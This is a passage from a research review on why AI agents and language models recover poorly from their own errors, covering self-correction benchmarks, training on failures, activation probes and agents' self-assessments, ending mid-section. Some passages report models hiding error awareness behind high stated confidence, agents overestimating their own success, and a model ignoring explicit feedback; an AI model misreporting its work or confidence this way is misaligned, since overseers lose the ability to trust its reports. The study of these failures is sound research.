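*CCTU* (2026) tests tool use under complicated constraints. Most models did better with reasoning on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not, and the paper attributes this largely to overthinking. In one example, a search by Claude Opus 4.6 failed. The model adjusted the search settings and found the answer with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it never found settings that worked, because it changed several at once in each attempt and couldn't tell which one was wrong.

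A second example involves a question about where a clash took place. With reasoning off, the model searched in turn for the two places named in the question and found the answer. With reasoning on, it tried to infer other locations. The paper also describes a run in which Seed-2.0-Pro received explicit feedback to call certain tools in parallel but ignored this requirement in its reasoning. These cases were selected to illustrate a problem, so they show that reasoning can interfere with recovery but not how often it does.

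Reasoning may also replace one kind of failure with another. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tests whether agents report their own progress reliably, and includes 11,520 checks with reasoning on or off. For one model, reasoning reduced failures by silent omission from 36.9% to 20.6%, but failures in which its actions diverged rose from 21.4% to 39.7%. The combined rate rose slightly, from 58.3% to 60.3%. A test that measured only one type of failure would have shown a large change, as with o1's shift from repetition to abandonment.

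The effect also depends on the task. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 by having them control simulated agents that act on what they see. When the models reasoned before each action, they did better at perception and planning but worse at tasks that needed precise movements, such as alignment and navigation. An agent that has knocked something over might therefore plan better how to pick it up but carry out the plan less well.

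None of these tests measures recovery directly, since an agent can score higher just by making fewer mistakes. Kraishan's small comparison did measure it, and the reasoning models detected fewer problems than their instruct counterparts and recovered no better. GPT-5, a reasoning model, did rise to first place on Recovery-Bench, but the models in that test differed in much more than their use of reasoning.

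It is still unclear whether reasoning training helps agents recover after an action has gone wrong. The benefit may be smaller than in mathematics, where the problem usually contains everything a model needs to find its mistake, so more thinking can be enough. After an agent's action goes wrong, the information it needs is often outside its context, for example in a file it hasn't opened or an account it hasn't checked. More reasoning then helps only if it leads the agent to look for that information.

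A completed action resembles the first answer in the SCoRe experiments, where researchers asked the model to revise an answer it had already given. Training Gemini on single answers improved its first answers but made it worse at revising them. An agent whose training rewarded only the reasoning before an answer could have the same weakness. Training on whole runs with tools would at least reward the agent for repairing its earlier actions.

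## Is poor recovery a gap in the training data?

Most of the text that language models learn from is finished work. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and people who write example answers for a model submit polished ones. The training data therefore contains few examples of someone making a mistake, noticing it and correcting it, which may be why models recover poorly from errors.

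Self-driving cars have had the same problem. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur et al., 2025) describes a driving program that learned only by imitating correct driving. On a real car, it gradually drifted until it straddled the edge of its lane, because its training had given it little guidance on returning to the middle. Its developers fixed this by shifting the camera's position at random during training and teaching the program to steer back.

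If language models have a similar gap, their training data should contain few corrections, they should fail to correct some errors they are able to fix, and training on corrections should help.

### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tests models on the same error in two places. Tsui either puts the error in the user's message and has the model reply, or writes it into the model's own answer and has the model continue from there.

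In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. The model explained that 1 + 1 is 2 when the wrong answer came from the user, but ended its turn without correcting it when the same sentence appeared in its own answer.

Tsui measures the difference with a quantity called the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

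Llama-3.1-8B, a small instruct model, solved 65.2% of school maths problems when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in its own answer. A model's blind spot is 0 if it does equally well in both conditions and 1 if it never recovers from errors in its own answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.971.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when it accounts for few errors. On a set of harder maths problems, the same model solved 18.1% in one condition and 2.0% in the other. That gap is only 16 points, compared with 63 points in school maths, but the blind spot was still 0.889.

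Tsui tested 14 open instruct models on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes made by a language model. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, two closed models from Anthropic. The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 open models, including when Tsui added a single word after the error in the model's own answer.

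| Condition | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in own answer | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in own answer, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in own answer, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Error in own answer, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models must have been able to correct many of the errors they left alone. However, every item in the test contains an error, so the results don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, which was the main problem when Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own work.

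Besides who made the error, the two conditions also differ in what would normally come next. A user's message calls for a reply, but after "The answer is 3" in the model's own turn, the answer looks complete, so the obvious next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects, and attributes the blind spot to the error's role in the conversation without claiming that models recognise their own writing.

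### An internal signal for who is speaking

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. Tsui recorded these numbers at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the two conditions:

d = average of (h_own − h_user)

Here h_own is the list of numbers when the error is in the model's answer, and h_user is the list when the error is in the user's message. The result, d, is a direction in the model's internal space that reflects the error's role in the conversation.

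If this direction, d, suppresses correction, subtracting it should help. Tsui subtracted three times d from Llama-3.1-8B's activations while the model processed errors in its own school maths answers, and its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. Subtracting a direction calculated from school maths also helped Llama with trivial questions and harder problems, so the effect isn't specific to one kind of task. When Tsui subtracted five times d, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens its own turn before correcting the error, as though it were replying to a user.

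This recovers less than half of the accuracy that Llama reached when the error was in the user's message. "Wait" causes almost no change along this direction, so it must work in some other way. The experiment shows that a conversational role can keep a model from using an ability it already has, but it doesn't show that training data caused this.

### Corrections in the training data

Tsui looked for a cause in the training data by counting words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hold on". In five ordinary sets of training examples, the median example contained none, and 95% contained at most one. In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

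These counts exaggerate the difference, because reasoning examples are much longer and so have more room for any word. A small reasoning set, s1K-1.1, also had a median of zero. Kou and colleagues showed in their work on "wait" that a correction word doesn't guarantee a correction. Even so, the five ordinary sets would give a model very few explicit corrections to learn from.

To add the missing material, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short examples of written reasoning from the set with a median of 30. The model's average blind spot fell by 76.0%, and its accuracy after an error in its own answer to a school maths problem rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the examples were not about maths, so the model had learned a general habit, not just maths.

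Part of the fall came from the trained model getting worse at correcting users' school maths errors, which makes the ratio look better. Its accuracy on those errors dropped from 65.2% to 55.6%. Without that drop, the blind spot in school maths would have been 0.44 instead of 0.35.

Using much more data of this kind made little difference to the blind spot. DeepSeek trained a model from the same Llama family on about 600,000 reasoning examples, more than 100 times as many as for Tsui's model. Its average blind spot was 0.21, compared with 0.22 for Tsui's model. However, it solved 59.9% of the school maths problems after an error in its own answer, compared with 36.3% for Tsui's model. A few thousand examples may therefore be enough to teach a model to try to correct its errors, and the rest of the training may make it better at finding the right answer.

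### The errors models really make

In most of these tests, the error came from an experimenter or another model. Tsui also collected errors that three small models (seven or eight billion parameters) had made on maths and factual questions and had not corrected. When Tsui showed each model its own errors as though a user had made them, the model corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the questions.

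The strongest reason to doubt that the blind spot explains much of poor self-correction is that Llama-3.1-8B rarely corrected its own errors even when they appeared in the user's message. It corrected 9.9% of them in one maths set, and leaving out the hardest problems raised this only to 12.4%. By comparison, it solved 65.2% of school maths problems when the user's message contained an inserted error. Moving a mistake to the user's message doesn't help if the model made it because it misunderstands the problem.

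The figures are low partly because Tsui's sample excludes every error that the model caught while writing, which leaves the ones hardest for it to notice. Tsui treats the result as a lower bound on how many of these errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The experiment also covers only small instruct models, and a larger one might know enough to correct more. But for these models, fixing 89% to 96% of the uncorrected errors seems to take more than changing the speaker label.

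### Teaching models with inserted errors

Wu and colleagues tried the driving developers' solution on language models. They tested three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. They trained one version of each model only on correct solutions and the other on a mixture in which 20% of solutions contained one to four inserted errors.

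For example, to multiply 1,234 by 5,678, the model has to add 9,872 and 86,380, which makes 96,252. In the altered solution:

1. The sum is wrong by one carried digit, giving 106,252.
2. The next line is "Ah! I made a mistake".
3. The solution repeats the addition correctly and continues.

The model was not trained to produce the wrong line, so it learned to respond to the error without learning to make it. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) applies the same approach to agents by keeping a failed action and its error message in the context without training the agent to imitate the action.

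To make the errors realistic, the researchers studied the mistakes that models made after training on correct solutions and built a program to produce similar ones. The program exactly reproduced at least 95 of 100 real multiplication errors from each model within 10,000 attempts per error.

Training on these errors raised accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 points. In Sudoku, it raised the accuracy of two of the models by about 10 points and didn't improve the third. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and let the trained models continue. Some of the errors came from the program, and others from the version of the model that had trained only on correct solutions.

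| Model and task | Noticed inserted errors | Noticed real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, noticing an error was not enough to correct it. In multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of inserted errors but only 40% of real ones. When the models noticed a real error but failed to correct it, they almost always wrote the same wrong step again. Choosing words more randomly didn't help.

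Wu and colleagues attribute the overlooked errors to a difference between the circumstances in which real errors occur and those in which their program introduced errors. The program chose each error without regard to what the model would find difficult at that point, whereas a real error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong. A possible alternative explanation is that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, but the models also overlooked real errors in Sudoku, where it is easy to check whether a number breaks the rules.

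A model may spot an inserted error because it would never have written that error itself. Its own error was the step to which it assigned the highest probability, so the error doesn't stand out. The study doesn't test this idea directly, but it would explain why a model announces a mistake and then repeats it.

These results make Tsui's training result harder to interpret, because Tsui didn't test whether the 5,306 examples helped Llama correct its own errors. Wu and colleagues' models also became good at correcting inserted errors, and only a test on real errors showed that they had learned little. Kumar and colleagues had earlier found that Gemini got worse at correcting its new mistakes after it was trained to imitate corrections of old ones.

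Wu and colleagues used very small models and did not train one with reinforcement learning for comparison. Their study shows that training on many realistic inserted errors can fail to teach recovery, but not that it must fail in larger models.

### Comparing training with and without failures

A fairer test of the hypothesis is to train two copies of a model on the same tasks and remove the failures from one copy's data. Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) did this in *Project Aletheia* with 496 solutions to logic puzzles. To solve each puzzle, a model must find a set of true or false values that satisfies a list of conditions. In the full solutions, a stronger model tried values, marked conflicts and backtracked. For the other copy's data, the researchers deleted the conflicts and the abandoned values.

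After training, the copy that had seen conflicts marked a conflict and went back in 2 of 40 new puzzles, and the other copy did so in none. If the training made no difference, both cases would still come from the same copy about half the time. A case also counted only if the model used the special conflict marker, which only the first copy had ever seen. Dixit and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept, and it is too small to support more than that.

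*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects by using the model's own failures. Its method, Pyligent, first trains a model on correct solutions. The model then explores from points along those solutions, and a program checks every step. When a branch fails, Pyligent creates a training example that tells the model to return to an earlier point and gives the reason. The cycle repeats with the newly trained model.

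| Task | Correct solutions only | With the model's own failures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Small Sudoku puzzles, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| Small Sudoku puzzles, hardest only | 48% | 66% |
| Rearranging stacks of blocks | 29% | 50% |

The hidden-graph task requires recovery the most. It shows the model only the moves available from its current position, so a legal step can lead to a dead end several moves later. The model trained only on correct solutions backtracked 0.47 times per problem on average, compared with 2.14 times for the model also trained on failures.

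Other results suggest that the timing of the data matters. A fresh model trained on all the examples from the cycles at once solved 69% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles, while the model that had generated the examples and learned from them in stages solved 82%. Examples may help a model more when they show its current mistakes, although training in stages differs in other ways too.

More practice at going back did not always help. When Beresnev and colleagues tripled the training on failed branches, the models chose better points to return to but usually solved fewer Sudoku puzzles. In the blocks task, going back helped with just over 11% of the problems that only the failure-trained model could solve, so most of the extra successes came from better forward moves. All of these tasks also have a program that can identify every wrong step, and few agents have such a program in ordinary work.

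### Training agents on broken tools

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) apply the hypothesis to agents in *PALADIN*. They added failures such as timeouts and malformed results to records of agents using tools, then had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries. This produced more than 50,000 training examples. When a tool call fails during a task, the system also searches a list of at least 55 example failures for the most similar one and gives the agent its recommended response.

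Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, recovered from 89.68% of failures, up from 23.75%. The paper's abstract gives the higher figure as 89.86%. The results without the list show that it accounted for part of this increase.

| Model | Untrained | PALADIN without the list | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
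| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

Training accounts for about half to two-thirds of the improvement, depending on the model. Other methods can also score high. CRITIC, in which the agent could consult recovery instructions 70% of the time, reached 76.3% with Gemma.

Another comparison in the same study gives mixed evidence for a data gap. For Gemma, training only on successful runs raised task success from 23.6% to 57.4% but recovery only from 23.8% to 32.8%. For Qwen, it raised task success from 37.5% to 60.4%, while recovery fell from 37.7% to 33.5%. These two models learned to do the tasks but learned little about handling tool failures. But Llama's recovery rate rose from 21.8% to 49.2%, about as much as it gained from PALADIN without the list. AM-Thinking V1 changed little on either measure.

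Whether PALADIN's gains carry over to real tools is less clear. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results using a guide to the expected responses, so agents could score well by imitating GPT-5's style of recovery. Vuddanti and colleagues report that agents kept 95.2% of their recovery performance on unfamiliar tools. But the recovery rates they report for unfamiliar errors are identical, for every model, to those in their main results, so they may not come from a separate test.

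### Training agents on their own failed calls

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own runs, but it can close the gap only if the model sometimes recovers, because training can't reward a recovery that never happens. *Bench2Robust* (2026) reports that random runs from an untrained model rarely contain enough successful recoveries. If a model recovers from some error 2% of the time and makes that error in all eight of its attempts, the chance that it recovers in at least one of them is only 15%. When all eight attempts fail equally, training has no better attempt to favour.

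Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, get around this by giving each failure more chances:

1. The model attempts a task several times, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes its better attempts more likely.
2. When an attempt contains a wrong tool call, a second model writes an error message for it.
3. The model makes several new attempts with the failed call and the message in its context, and training favours those that work.

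The method uses the most recent errors first, because older ones may no longer resemble the mistakes the model makes. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points on a version of the Berkeley tool-use test. Overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%, and the advantage remained when both methods had the same number of training updates.

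When the model practised on its own failures but got the same vague message after each one, its accuracy reached 44.00%, so the more specific messages accounted for most of the gain. The second model sees the correct call when it writes a message, but its instructions are not to give the answer away. One message that the researchers offer as an acceptable example comes close to giving it away, by telling the model that a parameter "expects value OPEN".

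The trained model also scored 2.5 to 12.2 points higher on five sets of customer-service tasks with different tools. These scores measure task success, not recovery, but they suggest the training helped beyond the original test. The result may depend on the training data. When Li and Cai ran the method on their own data, it helped Qwen3-8B slightly but made the smaller Qwen3-4B worse on average than with no training.

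### Learning without being told about the error

Zhang and colleagues always supply an error message. Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, also trains agents to recover when there may be none. It finds promising places to practise by comparing several runs of the same task:

- If two runs start identically but one ends better, a stronger model writes a hint about where the worse run went wrong.
- If a run returns to the same recent sequence of calls and results, the stronger model writes a hint about the loop.

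The software then restores the environment to its state after the poor decision, so the damage is still there. The agent reads the hint and tries to complete the task. Before training on this attempt, Li and Cai delete the hint, so the agent has to learn to make the same correction without it. The reward depends on how much better the new attempt ended than the original.

Li and Cai trained Qwen3-8B on one collection of tasks and tested it on two others. Their method raised its average score from 39.6 to 45.4, while a standard reinforcement learning method raised it to 41.3. A version that assigned credit to individual actions more precisely, but included no practice at recovering, reached 43.2, so the practice added about 2 points.

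The standard method reduced the number of errors but hardly changed the share that agents later corrected, which was 18.7% before training. In the formula for long tasks, it lowered e and left r almost the same. ReflectPO raised the share of corrected steps by a further 2.5 percentage points. The agent still left roughly four in five faulty steps uncorrected after practising on its own errors.

### Starting from a failed attempt

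Xie and colleagues trained a command-line agent, ReTerm, in a similar way. They had Qwen3.5-9B attempt tasks and saved the state of the computer each time it failed. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from there. They told it that the attempt had failed but not why. They kept about 10,000 runs and task instances from successful recoveries, after removing those that broke the task's rules or looped. The agent learned first by imitating some of these recoveries, then by reinforcement learning that included its own latest failures.

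Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. It recovered more often than an agent trained by standard reinforcement learning in all five categories of error the researchers examined. The gains carried over to other tasks, with scores rising 13.2 points in software repair, 11.0 in spreadsheets and 20.0 on AIME mathematics problems.

The mathematics result makes it harder to credit the whole improvement to recovery practice. AIME problems involve no damaged files or failed commands, so the agent probably also learned some general problem-solving from the stronger model. A clearer comparison would use the same stronger model to solve the same tasks from a clean start.

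### What kind of data is missing

The source of the errors in the training data seems to matter more than their number, so a shortage of corrections alone doesn't explain all of this evidence. A few thousand examples were enough to teach Llama to correct many errors inserted into its answers, but Wu and colleagues' models still didn't reliably correct real errors after training on about 100,000 inserted ones.

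The right source of recovery examples may depend on what goes wrong. A timeout looks the same to an agent whether a real server or an experimenter causes it, so developers can write useful examples in advance. This may be why PALADIN's agents improved so much with artificial faults. An agent's own mistakes depend on what it misunderstands and change as training improves it, so examples of them have to come from recent runs of the same model. DeLoop already uses an agent's own runs, by training it on its escapes from loops.

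Training on such data has solved only part of the problem. In most of these methods, the agent is told during training that something has gone wrong, through an error message or an instruction to recover, so it mainly learns what to do next. ReflectPO removes the hint before training, and its agents corrected only slightly more of their errors. The small models also failed to correct their own errors when the errors appeared to be a user's, which suggests that they often lacked the knowledge to see the mistake, and examples of recovery would not supply that knowledge.

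## Do models lack the ability to monitor themselves?

One explanation for the errors that remain after training on recoveries is that models lack *self-monitoring*, which means having an internal signal that one's work is going wrong and using it to change what one does. This claim has three versions:

- *There is no signal.* Nothing inside the model distinguishes its wrong steps from its right ones. In that case, nobody should be able to read its errors from its internal workings.
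- *There is a signal, but the model doesn't act on it.* Researchers should then be able to read errors that the model neither mentions nor corrects, and passing those readings back to the model should help it recover.
- *The model acts on signs of trouble only in familiar forms.* It might respond to an error message, which is common in training data, but ignore the same information in a table. Changing only the form should then change what the model does.

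The data-gap hypothesis attributes poor recovery to a shortage of examples, and that shortage could have produced any of the three deficits inside the model that these claims describe. The claims conflict with the hypothesis only if more examples of recovery would not supply the missing ability, and would teach a model to handle only the kinds of error they contain.

### Reading correctness from a model's activations

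A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes for each token, to predict, for example, whether an answer is right. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Reasoning models often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could predict which of these answers were correct. They split the reasoning of six models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model judge the answer in each part. They then trained probes to predict that judgement from the activations at the end of the part. Most probes scored above 0.7, and one for a 32-billion-parameter model scored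 above 0.9 on AIME problems.

The table shows how well probes for an 8-billion-parameter model carried over to other tests.

| Probe trained on | School maths | MATH | AIME | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between the two easier maths tests, but the one trained on school maths barely beat guessing on logic. The logic probe did better on maths than on logic, so correctness may be harder to detect in logic problems. The probes' probability estimates transferred less well than their rankings. The MATH probe's average gap between predicted and actual accuracy grew from 3 percentage points on MATH to 28 on AIME.

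Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to stop the model at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. The model wrote about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy hardly changed (88.2%, compared with 88.6%). Without the probe, the model had evidently kept working after its activations indicated a right answer. This is evidence of an unused signal for when to stop, but the experiment doesn't show that the signal could help the model fix a mistake.

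A probe on the related instruct model did much worse, which may mean that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal.

### Detecting an error or recognising a hard problem

A probe can score well without detecting any errors. Models get hard problems wrong more often, so a probe that recognises hard problems will usually rate wrong answers lower than right ones.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two software repairs that an agent attempted ten times each. It succeeded nine times on one and once on the other. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the runs and gives every run of the easy task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the hard task a 90% risk. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81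 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and it ties on the 18 pairs that come from the same task. If a tie counts as half, its AUROC is 0.90, although it can't distinguish a successful run of a task from a failed one.

In general, if w is the share of pairs that come from the same task,

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

In the example, w is 0.18. It was below 0.001 in the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, so the overall score gave almost no information about individual runs.

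Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same weakness in a published type of probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem from the first four tokens of its reasoning. Bulut's reconstruction of the probe scored 0.849 overall but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. In a larger set of answers by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut could predict success with a score of 0.873 using only the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, so the activations held a little information about the attempt itself.

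These results don't refute Zhang and colleagues, who tested their probes on completed intermediate answers, some of them from the same attempt. Bulut predicts that those probes would score substantially lower if each answer were compared only with other answers to the same problem.

### An error signal that doesn't help the model

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that models detect their own errors but hide them. Their probe scored 0.95 on complete solutions by a small Qwen model, while the model stated nearly the same confidence in wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as in right ones (4.87).

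They did compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In the small Qwen model, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones. The difference was much smaller in a 14-billion-parameter model. They found no reliable difference in a reasoning model, but they had only 14 suitable problems for it.

The researchers then tried to use the signal in four ways:

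- Shifting the activations away from the probe's "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points.
- Using the probe to choose among 12 attempts gave the small model 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.
- Having the model retry every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points. Having it retry only when its answer really was wrong raised accuracy by 1 point.
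- Copying activations from a right attempt into a wrong one reduced accuracy, in one setting to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can indicate errors but can't correct them. The results also have simpler explanations. For 88% of problems, at least one of the 12 attempts was right, so a probe that could reliably judge individual attempts should have chosen much better. Much of its high overall score probably comes from differences in problem difficulty. The model also failed to improve when it retried exactly the problems that needed it, so better monitoring would not have helped it much. The copying experiment mainly shows that transplanted activations can disrupt a model.

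### Probes on agents

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained probes on three coding models working as agents with a command line, a database or a Python interpreter. Probes on the activations at each action scored between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the probabilities the models gave to their own outputs. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports scores of 0.81 and 0.86 for two models after one round of a text-based crafting game. Neither result shows whether the method detects a failing run or only a difficult task.

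Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did separate them, by having two open models each attempt 500 software repairs ten times. They probed the activations after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task score was 0.513 for the first model and 0.509 for the second. For the first model, they had enough data to rule out a score above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

That is strong evidence against early forecasting, but it is less informative about self-monitoring, because a run that eventually fails may not yet contain an error for the model to detect at its fifth turn. Predictions from agents' visible behaviour improved later in some runs. For three older Llama models, the score within tasks rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, but for a stronger coding model it stayed near 0.5 even after 20 turns. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly reports that measures of uncertainty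 clearly separate failed from successful runs only near the end.

A better test is whether a model can locate an error that has already happened. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models transcripts of failed runs and asked which step had caused the failure. They also trained probes to identify that step from the models' activations. Every choice was between steps of the same run, so neither the models nor the probes could do well just by judging how hard the task was.

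| Transcripts | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (about 9 steps) | 11–24% | 37–48% | 22–38% |
| Long (about 29 steps) | 4–18% | 18–29% | 11–29% |

The table gives the range across the seven models. *Grafting* tries to turn the hidden information into an answer. The researchers found parts of the model that tended to focus on the failing step, and other parts that strongly influenced its answer. They then pushed the second group towards naming whichever step the first group focused on. This usually raised accuracy well above prompting, as we would expect if the models had information they weren't using.

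The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled transcripts and may have learned where in a run mistakes usually occur. The test sets were also small, with only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, judging from the percentages. The models were reading other agents' runs, so the results show that models can hold information about errors without using it, but not that they monitor their own work.

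### Changing an answer without noticing an error

A model can also change its answer without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its activations through the same layers repeatedly. For each of 260 multiple-choice questions, they recorded the answer the model would have given after each of 30 passes. When asked how to classify starfish, for example, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

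The researchers counted a reversal as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes and another later led for at least three and was the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, and the new answer was correct 52% of the time. Cui and Ye describe this as the ability "to be wrong, notice, and recover".

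The reversals don't require the model to detect an error. Suppose that "fish" immediately scores 2 because it resembles the question, while "echinoderm" starts at 0 and gains 0.1 with each pass as the model retrieves what it has learned about starfish. "Echinoderm" takes the lead on the 21st pass. This switch counts as backtracking, even though nothing in the process represents an error. To show that the model monitors itself, researchers would have to find a signal that appears before the switch and show that removing it prevents the switch without disrupting the rest of the computation.

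### Whether agents can predict their own failure

Agents' estimates of their own success test more directly whether they use such a signal. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three leading models of the time on 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of the same model reviewed the work, either partway through or after it ended, and estimated the chance of success.

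| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell about as much during successful runs as during failed ones, so the drop is not good evidence that the models were growing aware of trouble. The average estimates for the two stayed within 5 points of each other, and AUROC during the run was between 0.49 and 0.64. Claude's estimate at the halfway point was only 10 points too high on average, but it hardly distinguished success from failure, which made it useless for deciding when to change course.

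Asking reviewers to find bugs, rather than whether the finished work was correct, cut the share of failed tasks that got at least a 70% estimated chance of success from 72% to 45%. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance because it looked like existing code. A reviewer asked to find problems noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The model was able to find the flaw but didn't look for it under the ordinary instruction.

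Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its estimates of success equally for good and bad work, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed work, though the sample was too small to be sure. Searching for bugs also took almost twice as many steps.

Later work also suggests that agents overestimate their own performance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but was still useful for ranking. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their scores on long, specialised tasks, and more reasoning had virtually no effect on the size of the error.

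Kaddour and colleagues used a fresh copy of the model for each estimate, so their results show what a model can judge from the record of a run. An agent in the middle of its own run might do better or worse.

### Reporting an internal state

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tested more directly whether models have access to their own activations. To count as introspection, a model's report had to be accurate and depend on the state it described. The model also had to get the information internally, not by reading its own earlier output.

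In one experiment, researchers recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. They then added them to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought.

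A second experiment is closer to error detection. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When the researchers also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the answer, it was more likely to say the word was intentional, and it made up a reason for it. The model's judgement therefore depends partly on a record of what it had been about to say.

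A check of this kind could catch a slip, where the output differs from the intention, but not a mistaken intention. The telephone company's agent that switched on roaming for the wrong line presumably meant to choose that line, so its action would have matched its intention.

### Noticing an error and making it anyway

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes *answer thrashing*, in which the model switched back and forth between two answers during training. In one example, it repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 but wrote 48. It also wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", but still submitted 48.

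The correct answer was 24, but the training data listed 48, so training rewarded the wrong answer. Anthropic traced the model's "48" to an internal feature that was already active while the model read the problem. The model appears to have memorised the wrong answer, which conflicted with its own calculation. Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use.

The model clearly detected the contradiction, so the problem here was control. The episode shows that a model can notice an error and still be unable to avoid it. But the wrong number appeared in the model's own text, so the model needed no hidden signal to notice it. Training had also specifically rewarded the mistake, a situation few agents face.

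### The same information in another form

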